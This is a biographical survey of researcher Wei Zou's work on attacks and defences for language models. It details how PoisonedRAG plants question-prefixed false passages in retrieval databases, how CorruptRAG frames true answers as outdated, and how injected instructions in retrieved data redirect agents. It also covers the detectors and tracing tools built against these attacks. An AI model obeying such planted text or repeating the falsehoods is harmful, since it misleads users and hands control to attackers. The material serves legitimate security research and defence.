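# Wei Zou: Penn State researcher on attacks and defences for language models

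## Education, research group and list of publications

Wei Zou is a doctoral researcher at Pennsylvania State University's College of Information Sciences and Technology. Zou works on attacks against large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on defences against those attacks. Zou is known mainly for PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants a few false texts in the database a language model consults before it answers. Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues presented the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2025) at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main academic conferences on computer security. Zou and Geng share first authorship.

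On a homepage from June 2025, Zou lists a Bachelor of Economics from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics and a master's programme in computational and applied mathematics at the University of Chicago, both without years. Zou was then a second-year doctoral student under Jinyuan Jia, an assistant professor in the college, and gave "Trustworthy ML" (machine learning) as a research interest. According to Jia's September 2025 list of students, Zou began the doctorate in August 2023, which would make 2026–27 the fourth year.

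In April 2026, *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave a Penn State address for Zou. Penn State's college directory still listed a Wei Zou in August 2026, though the search listing gave no role. No public record of an internship, a finished thesis or a new post has turned up.

### Collaborators

Jia co-authored all of Zou's papers except one from 2022, which predates Zou's doctorate. Penn State's faculty entry, *Jinyuan Jia*, lists a 2022 doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Duke University and earlier degrees from China and Iowa State University. Neil Zhenqiang Gong supervised Jia's doctorate, and Jia was then a postdoctoral researcher with Bo Li at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

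Several of Zou's co-authors have worked in Gong's laboratory. Binghui Wang of the Illinois Institute of Technology, the third author of PoisonedRAG, finished a doctorate under Gong at Iowa State in 2019, according to Duke University's *Current Group Members*. Wenjie Qu, who led a paper on watermarks to which Zou contributed, was an undergraduate in the group. Gong also worked with Zou directly, as the fifth of six authors on *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a detector for malicious instructions.

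These ties affect how much a citation shows about a paper's reception. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), for instance, cites PIShield among the existing detection defences, but three of the four people who wrote LongPIBench also wrote PIShield. The citation is therefore little evidence of what researchers outside the group think of PIShield.

Among the students, Yanting Wang has written the most papers with Zou, five in all. Both began under Jia in August 2023. Wang studied mechanical engineering and computer science as an undergraduate and took a master's degree at Duke. On a publication list from January 2026, Wang marks TracLLM, a method for tracing which texts led a model to its output, as an equal contribution with Zou.

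Geng was an undergraduate at Wuhan University when PoisonedRAG first appeared in 2024, and moved to Penn State for a doctorate that August. In a CV from April 2026, Geng claims to be the lead contributor to the project's public code, although the attack is sometimes credited to Zou alone.

### Publications

Zou's homepage lists five papers. Wang's list adds TracLLM and PIShield, and AgentWatcher and CleanBase followed in the spring of 2026. The source for CleanBase is the *Wei Zou* author page on a paper index that Teycir Ben Soltane runs. This is very likely the same Zou, because Jia is also listed as an author and the subject is so close to that of PoisonedRAG.

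| Year | Paper | Venue | Zou's place | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition | Preprint | Second of two, equal contribution | Robustness of speech recognition |
| 2024 | FCert | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024 | Second of three | Provable robustness for classifiers that learn from a few examples |
| 2024 | MMCert | CVPR (computer vision), 2024 | Third of four | Provable defence for models that take several kinds of input |
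| 2024 | Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text | USENIX Security, 2025 | Seventh of nine | A hidden message in machine-written text |
| 2024 | PoisonedRAG | USENIX Security, 2025 | First of four, equal contribution with Geng | False texts in the database a model reads from |
| 2025 | TracLLM | USENIX Security, 2025 | Second of four, equal contribution with Wang | Tracing an output to the texts responsible for it |
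| October 2025 | PIShield | Preprint | First of six | Detecting malicious instructions from a model's internal signals |
| April 2026 | AgentWatcher | Preprint | Second of four | Detecting malicious instructions with written rules |
| May 2026 | CleanBase | Preprint | Third of five | Finding malicious documents by their unusual similarity to one another |

Zou is fourth of seven authors on the watermark paper in the homepage's 2024 listing, but seventh of nine on the conference version, according to the *Wei Zou* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography. PoisonedRAG, an attack, and TracLLM, a tool for investigating such attacks, came from the same small group. They appear consecutively in the 2025 USENIX proceedings, where TracLLM begins on page 3845, according to dblp's *Yanting Wang 0001* page.

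*CleanBase* is the most recent paper that can reasonably go on the list. Jia's group has published other work on the same subjects without Zou, including *LongPIBench* (August 2026) and two papers from April 2026. *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) reduces the computing resources needed for automated attack tests, and *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues) provides a common platform for testing attacks and defences.

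Other researchers share the name Wei Zou, which makes publications hard to attribute. The dblp page collects papers that nobody has yet assigned to a particular Wei Zou. It lists more than a hundred journal articles, including a 2026 paper on classifying brain tumours in MRI scans. Ben Soltane's index also mixes in a paper on boiling by Xianwei Zou.

A more important uncertain case is "Poison Once, Exploit Forever" (April 2026), which lists a Wei Zou as first of ten authors. It describes an attack on web agents, which are language models that operate websites for a user. The agent views a page with malicious content and stores what it saw, and this memory then compromises its behaviour on other sites and in later sessions. The attacker needs no direct access to the memory. The subject fits Zou's work closely, and *MemVenom* (2026), a paper on a similar attack, cites it along with PoisonedRAG.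 But the index shows no Penn State affiliation, and the three co-authors it names do not appear on Zou's other papers. If this is the same person, the unfamiliar team might reflect time spent outside Jia's group. The paper does not belong in Zou's record unless a homepage or an affiliation confirms the match.

Zou seems to have published no interviews, essays or policy statements. A news search found none, and Zou's homepage lists only papers, code and one service role, reviewing for the journal *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*. Any view attributed to Zou therefore comes from a jointly written paper and is equally that of the co-authors.

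### Retrieval, prompt injection and false statements

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which stops at a certain date and has gaps. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model texts when a user asks a question. A RAG system combines the language model with a knowledge database, which may hold millions of texts from sources such as Wikipedia or news sites, and a retriever that searches the database. The first version of *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system works in two steps.

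In the retrieval step, the retriever turns the question *Q* and every text *T* in the database into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then scores each text by how close its vector lies to that of the question:

$$S(Q,T)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the vectors (some retrievers use one encoder for both), and Sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The retriever keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores. In the answering step, the language model receives the question and those *k* texts and writes its answer from them. Neither step checks whether a text is true.

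Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. A prompt usually combines an instruction from the user or the application's provider with data such as emails or web pages. An attacker who can write to the data hides an instruction there, and the model may follow it. Liu and colleagues explain that the attack works because models cannot reliably tell a trusted instruction from other text in the same prompt. They mention news reports of researchers who used white or very small type to hide text in their manuscripts asking any AI reviewer for a high rating.

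Injected instructions can be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. If a user asks an assistant to deal with an email from Alice, the instructions in that email are part of the task. AgentWatcher, by Wang and colleagues, defines the difference in explicit rules. Text in untrusted data counts as an injection if it gives the agent orders that take control away from the original task, but instructions that the task requires do not count. In one example, a user asks an agent to find and pay an electricity bill, and a passage in the retrieved data tells the agent to send money to another account first.

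AgentWatcher applies these rules in two stages. It first uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each piece of input bears on each piece of output, to find the passages most responsible for the action the agent is about to take. A second language model then reads only those passages, the user's task, the proposed action and the rules, and gives a verdict with reasons. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use software tools, 22% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents. AgentWatcher cut that to 1% or less, while the agents' performance on tasks without attacks fell from 73% to 71%.

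Those are strong numbers, but AgentDojo's attacks follow fixed templates. Geng and colleagues, from the same group, criticised this kind of test in PIArena that same month because a real attacker would revise a failed attempt. In AgentWatcher, Wang and colleagues also implicitly criticise PIShield, which Zou had led six months earlier, by placing it among detectors whose decisions are hard to interpret.

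A knowledge corruption attack, such as PoisonedRAG, plants false information rather than instructions. Suppose an attacker wants a RAG system to name Tim Cook when someone asks who runs OpenAI. Prompt injection would plant a command to output "Tim Cook" in response to that question. Knowledge corruption plants a passage stating that Tim Cook is OpenAI's chief executive, and the model repeats it while doing what its user asked. Zou and colleagues see two advantages in the false statement. A planted command is easier to detect because it looks like a command, and ordinary prompt injection isn't designed to get past the retriever, which skips text that doesn't resemble the question.

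In FlashRT, Wang and colleagues treat the two attacks as a single problem, in which the attacker inserts text built around either an instruction or a false claim to make a chosen output as likely as possible. Geng and colleagues found that when the attacker wants a wrong answer to the user's own question, prompt injection can become plain disinformation and many defences stop working. A defence that checks for departures from the user's task cannot detect such an attack, because the model is still doing that task. Disinformation seems harder to defend against than injected instructions, since telling a false passage from a true one takes knowledge of the subject, not just the ability to recognise commands.

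The attacker's assumed level of access also varies from paper to paper. In PoisonedRAG, "white-box" and "black-box" refer only to access to the retriever. The white-box attacker knows the retriever's parameters. This is realistic where a system uses a publicly available retriever, and it follows the old rule in cryptography that security should not depend on a secret design. The black-box attacker does not know the parameters and cannot query the retriever, which is stricter than the usual meaning of the term. Neither attacker can read the database or query the language model. PIShield's white-box attacker, by contrast, has full access to the language model and the detector.

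## PoisonedRAG: false texts in the database a model reads from

Zou and colleagues posted PoisonedRAG as a preprint on 12 February 2024, revised it twice that August, and presented it at USENIX Security in August 2025. By then they had changed "Knowledge Poisoning Attacks" in the title to "Knowledge Corruption Attacks", though some later papers still cite the original title. The experiments used language models from 2023 or earlier, so the results were for older models by the time of the conference.

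### The attacker's aim and means

The attacker picks some questions and chooses the answer the system should give to each, as in the Tim Cook example. Zou and colleagues also imagine a shopping assistant that always recommends one brand, and a financial assistant that falsely reports a company's bankruptcy. The attacker can act only by adding a few texts per question to the knowledge database.

An attacker could get those texts into the database by editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or setting up a website that the system's operator will collect, and an employee could add files to a company's private database. Zou and colleagues therefore call the knowledge database a "new and practical attack surface". For Wikipedia, they rely on an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. Their experiments start with the false texts already in the database, so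 the success rates below don't account for the chance that a Wikipedia editor or a site moderator removes a text first.

The attacker's goal is to choose a set of false texts, $G$, that solves

$$\max_{G}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\,E(Q_i;\,D\cup G)\big)=R_i\Big)$$

This expression is the attack success rate. $M$ is the number of targeted questions, $Q_i$ is one of them, and $R_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. $D$ is the clean database, and $E(Q_i; D\cup G)$ is the set of *k* texts that the retriever returns after the false texts $G$ are added. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise.

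An attacker who can see neither the database nor the language model cannot solve this directly. Zou and colleagues instead derive two conditions for each false text:

- **Retrieval condition:** the text must rank among the *k* that the retriever returns for the question.
- **Generation condition:** the model must give the attacker's answer when the false text is the only one it reads.

The generation condition is based on the idea that a text which leads the model to the attacker's answer on its own is also more likely to do so alongside other texts. The paper calls both conditions "necessary", but this one is closer to a rule of thumb, because a passage that works alone can still fail when a genuine passage contradicts it. The main criticism of PoisonedRAG starts from this weakness.

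### Why the text has two parts

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will almost certainly reach the model, but it contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces, $P = S \oplus I$, where $I$ contains the false claim and $S$ gets the retriever to select the text.

The attacker has a language model write $I$, a passage of about 30 words that supports the chosen answer. The attacker then asks a model the question with only $I$ as context, and requests a new version of $I$ if the model doesn't give the chosen answer. When GPT-4 wrote the passages, this took between one and three attempts on average. The attacker's model can differ from the one in the target system.

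In the black-box setting, $S$ is the question itself. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever, but any sensible retriever should score a question as very similar to itself, and repeating the question does not weaken the claim that follows. In the white-box setting the attacker can calculate similarity scores, and so looks for the opening that maximises them:

$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\;\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

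The search begins with the question and swaps words to raise the score. Zou and colleagues mostly used HotFlip, an existing method that uses the retriever's gradients to choose replacements. TextFooler, an alternative, substitutes synonyms, which takes longer but keeps the text more natural.

### Experiments

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public question sets, each with its own database: Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts), HotpotQA (5,233,329) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823). They chose 100 factual questions from each set and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer for each. They planted five false texts per question, and the retriever passed five texts to the model.

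The black-box attack succeeded against Google's PaLM 2 on 97% of the targets from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Its success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across all eight models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. A program counted an attack as successful if the chosen answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This test is crude, but when the researchers read the replies from five of the models, the success rates they found on Natural Questions were within eight percentage points of the program's.

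The comparison with other attacks shows what each part of the text contributes. All figures are success rates with PaLM 2.

| Attack | Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attack | The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Corpus poisoning | Characters optimised for retrieval | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| GCG | Characters optimised to force the answer | 2% | 1% | 2% |
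| Prompt injection | A command that includes the question | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| Disinformation | The false passage alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Question plus false passage | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Optimised opening plus false passage | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The first three attacks fail because each meets at most one condition. Adding the question to the false passage makes a large difference on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. It makes no difference on HotpotQA, where the retriever found the passage almost every time without the question, and plain disinformation did slightly better than PoisonedRAG. The paper's general claim that PoisonedRAG outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

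The white-box attack, which uses the retriever's parameters, usually got more false texts retrieved than the black-box attack, but its success rate was sometimes lower. Zou and colleagues suspect that its word swaps slightly damage the meaning, and that an intact question at the start of a text helps persuade the model. Keeping the retriever secret therefore offers little protection.

The attack also worked on larger and more elaborate systems. On a chatbot built from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with 21 million passages, the black-box version succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time. Its success rate fell to between 73% and 87% on Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that assess the retrieved texts before relying on them. Checking relevance is a poor way to detect the false texts, because they are relevant to the question. The attack was less successful against an agent that wrote its own searches,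 with rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets.

The attack also has little effect on questions it does not target. Among 1,000 such questions, the black-box texts were retrieved for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. This makes the attack hard to notice but requires the attacker to anticipate each question. Zou and colleagues wrote the texts for each question separately and left joint attacks on many questions to future work. The Penn State group took up that problem without Zou in a follow-up, UniC-RAG.

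### Do the false texts have to outnumber the true ones?

Five false texts can take all five places among the texts the model reads. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this is why PoisonedRAG works. In their view, it succeeds only when the retrieved false texts outnumber the retrieved texts that support the correct answer. Planting that many takes a lot of resources and makes detection more likely. They checked 50 ordinary queries from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three supporting texts in the top five, so five false ones would easily outnumber them.

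PoisonedRAG's own experiments partly support them. The attack's success rate rose with the number of false texts until there were enough to fill every place among the retrieved texts, then levelled off. It fell when the retriever returned more texts than the attacker had planted. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack succeeded 48% of the time when exactly one of the five retrieved texts was false, 76% with two, 84% with three and 100% with five.

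The word "only" is hard to reconcile with a 48% success rate for a single text, or with the critics' own tests. When Zhang and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG text per question, it succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions targets and 60% to 83% of HotpotQA targets, depending on which of four OpenAI models wrote the answers.

The likely explanation is that many clean texts don't support the right answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that for most questions in the original Natural Questions database, only one of the top five texts does. The others are mostly irrelevant. When one false text is added, the model has one false text and one true one to answer from, and with no reason to prefer either, it will be wrong about half the time.

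The objection is much stronger when the database contains several correct texts on the question. In their study of practical attacks, Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts for each targeted question and had the retriever return ten texts. With GPT-4o-mini answering, a single PoisonedRAG text then succeeded on 14% of Natural Questions targets, down from 69%, and on 1% of HotpotQA targets, down from 83%.

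The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues showed the same pattern with five false texts per question. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on the original Natural Questions database, 11% after they added five correct texts per question and 3% after they added thirty. However, the test unusually favoured the defender, because each correct text began with the targeted question, as PoisonedRAG's false texts do, and so competed directly with them for retrieval. A real operator would not know which questions to prepare for. The results suggest that PoisonedRAG is more dangerous for obscure facts than for facts that many sources repeat.

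The critics' alternative, CorruptRAG, needs only one false text per question. It keeps the two-part design, but the text now describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the attacker's answer as the latest finding. This addresses the weakness in the generation condition because the false text rebuts in advance the texts that will contradict it. The attacker must know the correct answer, but this is rarely an obstacle. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of targets across three question sets and four models, and on at least 72% after Zhang and colleagues added the correct texts.

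In the same single-text tests, ordinary prompt injection also beat PoisonedRAG, with a success rate of 85% against 69% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. But when another language model screened the texts for explicit instructions, prompt injection's success rate fell to 6%, while CorruptRAG's stayed above 90%. This supports the argument by Zou and colleagues that false statements are harder to spot than commands.

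CorruptRAG looks weaker in the later benchmark. With five correct texts added per question, one version succeeded on 14% of Natural Questions targets and the other on 50%, partly because the retriever often did not retrieve the planted texts. Both papers come largely from the same researchers, led by Baolei Zhang at Nankai University in China. The papers are the main outside check on PoisonedRAG, though the researchers had a rival attack to promote. One of the researchers, Minghong Fang, had written a 2020 paper with Jia and Gong.

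### Newer models

The benchmark's 62% success rate is far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, even though Zhang and colleagues used the original code. Much of the gap comes from the model that writes the false passages. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to save money, and it often failed to write a persuasive one within the allowed number of attempts, which they attribute to its weaker abilities and its safety training. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, success against a system running GPT-4o-mini rose to 84%. The highest black-box success rate, 85%, came from passages written by GPT-4 against a system running GPT-4.1.

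In these tests, using a newer model to answer the questions gave little protection, and a better writer of the false texts helped the attacker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception. It resisted targeted attacks markedly better than the other nine models that Zhang and colleagues compared, which included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4. This suggests that developers can improve a model's resistance to false context. All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, and more recent ones may behave differently.

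The attack's success also depended on the system's design. It was less effective in conversations over several turns, where the system rewrites each question before searching, so the planted text matches it less closely. FLARE, a design that searches only when the model's confidence in its answer is low, was also fairly robust. It avoids false texts by not searching, so it helps less with the recent or specialised questions for which people use RAG.

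### Defences

Zou and colleagues tried four defences of their own, mostly adapted from work on other attacks:

- **Paraphrasing** rewords the user's question before the search, so that it no longer matches the planted text. Black-box success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
- **Perplexity detection** looks for text that a language model finds improbable, a sign of poor quality. GPT-4's false passages read as fluently as genuine ones, so a filter strict enough to catch most of them would also discard a large share of the clean texts.
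- **Duplicate filtering** removes identical texts. It had no effect, because the writer model words each passage differently.
- **Knowledge expansion** retrieves more texts in order to dilute the false ones. With 50 texts instead of five, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA targets.

Knowledge expansion worked far better than the other defences, cutting the attack's success rate on HotpotQA by more than half. Zou and colleagues still judge it insufficient, because an attacker can respond by planting more texts and the model has to read ten times as much for every question. They conclude that new defences are needed.

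Later tests mostly support that conclusion. The benchmark includes seven defences, several designed for RAG. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. Without an attack, the undefended system answered 82% of these questions correctly.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 62% | 25% |
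| Norm filter | Removes texts whose vectors are abnormally long | 61% | 27% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes texts that read unnaturally | 60% | 27% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the texts with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 39% |
| InstructRAG | Makes the model explain its answer and judge whether the texts help | 57% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each text separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 43% |
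| TrustRAG | Groups similar texts, drops suspect groups, then adds the model's own knowledge | 5% | 68% |

TrustRAG is the only defence that comes close to stopping the attack, but its filter often threw out all the retrieved texts, even when every one was genuine. In most settings its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary system that was not under attack, a loss that removes much of the benefit of RAG. Zhang and colleagues also used existing attacks, so the 5% is weak evidence of how TrustRAG would perform against an attacker who knows it is in place.

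PIArena's 2026 results on disinformation also support the call for new defences. CleanBase, the similarity-based detector that Zou co-authored that year, should easily detect PoisonedRAG, because in the black-box setting all the false texts for a question open with the same words. An attack that plants a single text per question, such as CorruptRAG, would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

Another option is to find the false texts after they have done harm. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the top five texts for that question again and asks a language model whether each one would lead to the reported answer, regardless of whether it is true. It removes those that would and repeats the search until it has five texts that pass.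 TracLLM, Zou's tracing method, can also be used to find false texts.

RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of texts correctly in tests against PoisonedRAG. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of false ones. Its accuracy stayed above 96% when Zhang and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew how it worked and disguised their texts by adding the correct answer.

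The method depends on someone noticing the error, which is least likely when the user had no idea of the answer beforehand. The language model also checks only whether a text supports the reported answer, not whether that answer is wrong. A user who mistakenly or maliciously reported a correct answer could therefore presumably cause the system to delete true texts.

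## TracLLM and PIShield: tracing and detecting malicious text

After PoisonedRAG, Zou helped develop two defences against malicious text in what a language model reads. TracLLM traces a bad answer back to the texts that caused it. PIShield checks a text for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

In the PIShield paper, Zou and colleagues sort defences against prompt injection into three families. Prevention methods train a model to ignore injected instructions or limit what it is allowed to do. Detection methods decide whether the data contain an injection. Attribution methods find the passages responsible after an attack is discovered. They suggest combining the three in layers, since each deals with a different part of the problem.

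### Why causes are hard to trace

Context traceback is the task of finding which texts in a model's input were responsible for its output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a case from 2024, when Google's AI Overviews told a user to add glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice came from a Reddit joke that the system had retrieved. Developers can use context traceback to debug a system or investigate an attack, and users can use it to see where an answer came from.

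The simplest method gives the model one text at a time and measures how probable the output becomes. If $O$ is the output, $I$ the instruction and $T_i$ one of the texts, the score is

$$s_i=p(O\mid I\oplus T_i)$$

This is fast, but it fails when an answer depends on two texts together. If one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie.

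Another method, leave-one-out, removes one text at a time and measures how far the probability drops. It fails when several texts support the same answer, because the others make up for the missing one. PoisonedRAG creates this situation by planting five false texts per question. On Natural Questions, leave-one-out found only 24% of them.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both problems. The method adds the texts in a random order, records how much each one raises the probability of the output, and averages these increases over many orders. The result is accurate with enough orders, but each order takes one model run per text. With 20 orders, Wang and colleagues needed 4,280 seconds (about 71 minutes) to trace a single answer in NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories.

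Asking a model to cite its sources is much faster but easy to manipulate. GPT-4o's citations were 88% correct on Natural Questions, but 50% correct when the false texts also included an instruction not to cite them.

### How TracLLM searches

TracLLM scores groups of texts and discards the groups that seem irrelevant. The user sets *K*, the number of texts to find. Suppose that *K* is 2 and the input has 16 texts. Text 3 states that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!", text 14 tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase, and the model has answered "Pwned!". The search then takes three rounds:

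1. TracLLM halves the input until it has more than *K* groups, which here means four groups of four. It scores them and keeps the best two, texts 1–4 and texts 13–16.
2. It halves those groups into four pairs, scores the pairs and keeps texts 3–4 and texts 13–14.
3. It halves the pairs into single texts, scores them and returns texts 3 and 14.

TracLLM can use any existing method to score the groups. With Shapley values, the group containing text 3 raises the probability of "Pwned!" only if text 14 has already been added, which happens in half of all the orders in which the groups can be added. In an idealised case, the two groups that matter would each score 0.5 and the other two zero. If TracLLM scored each group alone, all four would score zero.

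In this example, each random order takes 12 runs of the model over the whole search, compared with 16 for ordinary Shapley values. The saving grows with the number of texts, because the number of rounds rises only with its logarithm. For 200 texts and a *K* of 5, the search needs at most 58 runs per order instead of 200.

TracLLM improves the scores in two further steps. The first, denoising, averages only the largest 20% of the increases. In half of the orders above, text 3 produces no increase because text 14 has not yet been added, which lowers text 3's average. Denoising would raise its score from 0.5 to 1. In one test on PoisonedRAG, denoising raised the Shapley version's precision (the share of returned texts that were malicious) from 78% to 90%.

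TracLLM's second step combines methods by running the search with single-text, leave-one-out and Shapley scores and giving each text the highest of the three. No single method was best in every setting, and the combination did about as well as the best one or better.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, if *K* is large enough, the Shapley version finds every responsible text in two idealised cases, one where the output appears only when all the responsible texts are present and one where any one of them is sufficient. They argue that an attacker will therefore struggle to write a text that is both effective and hard to trace. But the proof assumes exact Shapley values, whereas the software estimates them from a sample of orders, and real models rarely fit either case.

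### Accuracy and running time

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and set *K* to 5. For PoisonedRAG, five of the 50 retrieved texts could be false. For prompt injection, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents, most of them longer than 10,000 words. The table compares TracLLM with the single-text method.

| Attack | Data | Malicious texts found by TracLLM | Time | Found by single-text scoring | Time |
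|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 89% | 144 s | 87% | 1.8 s |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 80% | 135 s | 77% | 2.1 s |
| PoisonedRAG | MS-MARCO | 79% | 96 s | 76% | 2.0 s |
| Prompt injection | MuSiQue | 77% | 404 s | 77% | 4.2 s |
| Prompt injection | NarrativeQA | 84% | 645 s | 83% | 5.4 s |
| Prompt injection | QMSum | 77% | 359 s | 77% | 4.0 s |

The prompt injection figures understate TracLLM's accuracy. An inserted instruction could run across two passages, so there were often more than five malicious passages to find. Between 94% and 98% of the passages TracLLM returned were malicious.

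Against these attacks, TracLLM was hardly better than the simplest method and took roughly 50 to 120 times as long. It did better when malicious texts were few or depended on one another. With a single PoisonedRAG text per question, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, compared with 78% for single-text scoring. When an injection needed two texts to work, TracLLM found 95% of them, compared with 14% for single-text scoring. TracLLM is therefore most useful against an attacker who spreads an attack over several harmless-looking passages.

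With three false texts planted per question, removing the texts that TracLLM identified cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 50% to 7%. Without any attack, the model gave the wrong answer in 5% of cases.

But TracLLM always returns *K* texts, however many are malicious. If an attacker planted one and *K* is 5, at least four of the returned texts are harmless, so someone still has to read all five. Like RAGForensics, TracLLM doesn't determine whether the answer is false.

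TracLLM's main limitation is that it can take up to 11 minutes per answer on a server with four high-end graphics processors, which is too slow to check answers as users receive them. Wang and colleagues recommend it for investigations and debugging, where speed matters less.

Jia's group addressed this problem without Zou. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, which a model already computes when it processes text. It averages only the highest weights in each text, because only a few tokens (words or parts of words) carry a useful signal. When several malicious texts support the same answer, the model's attention is split among them, so AttnTrace also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the input, which contain fewer malicious texts.

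AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM. It was also more accurate, with precision and recall of 95% on HotpotQA, compared with 80% for TracLLM. For most purposes it replaces TracLLM, but it needs access to a model's internals, so if the model that gave the answer is closed, an investigator has to use an open one instead. TracLLM can work with a closed model by comparing the wording of its outputs.

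### How PIShield detects instructions

Tracing begins only after someone notices a bad output. PIShield, which Zou and colleagues posted in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, examines the data before the model responds. It assumes that injected content is itself an instruction, so a model trained to follow instructions should react differently to text that contains one. PIShield looks for that difference inside the model.

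A language model keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At the last token of the input, it combines information from all the earlier tokens and determines what the model will write next. PIShield gives the model the untrusted data without the user's task and reads the last token's vector $h$ at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then calculates the probability that the data contain an injection:

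$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. PIShield flags any text that scores above 0.5. The model doesn't need to be retrained or to generate a reply.

Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 20,000 examples. Half were clean texts, drawn equally from Wikipedia and from the data portions of Alpaca, a public collection of tasks for language models. The other half contained Alpaca instructions. Of these examples, 5,000 had an instruction at a random point in a Wikipedia text, 2,500 had a complete task added to the end of clean data, and 2,500 consisted of an instruction alone. Since most of these instructions are ordinary tasks, the classifier seems to learn to recognise instructions in general rather than malicious ones.

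To choose the layer, the researchers trained a classifier on each layer with 80% of the examples and picked the layer whose classifier was most accurate on the remaining 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this was layer 14. The final layer did less well, perhaps because it specialises in predicting the next token. No layer worked well in a version of the same model without instruction training, which is good evidence for the premise.

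### Results and comparisons

PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean inputs on average across six datasets, and missed 1.4% of attacks across eight. The table gives the averages for PIShield and the eight baselines.

| Detector | How it works | False positives | False negatives | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-deberta | Small trained classifier | 10.1% | 75.9% | 0.012 |
| PromptGuard | Small trained classifier from Meta | 40.3% | 8.7% | 0.012 |
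| InjecGuard | Classifier trained to limit false alarms | 8.2% | 66.3% | 0.014 |
| PIGuard | Classifier trained to limit false alarms | 0.7% | 70.2% | 0.013 |
| PromptArmor | Asks GPT-4o-mini whether the data contain an injection | 1.3% | 45.9% | 1.044 |
| DataSentinel | Language model trained against a simulated attacker | 33.6% | 10.4% | 0.753 |
| AttentionTracker | Looks for attention moving away from the user's instruction | 32.8% | 55.3% | 0.038 |
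| TaskTracker | Compares internal states before and after the model reads the data | 27.4% | 31.7% | 0.519 |
| PIShield | Linear classifier on the residual stream | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.033 |

PIShield runs about 23 times faster than DataSentinel, which was the best of the slower baselines at catching attacks. The two performed similarly on short inputs, though the averages don't show this. DataSentinel's error rates on those inputs were 0% or 1% on the four matching pairs of datasets, but it flagged every clean long document as an attack. Some baselines can't read a long document in one piece, so the researchers split it into segments and counted the whole document as an attack if any segment was flagged. This probably added to those baselines' false positives.

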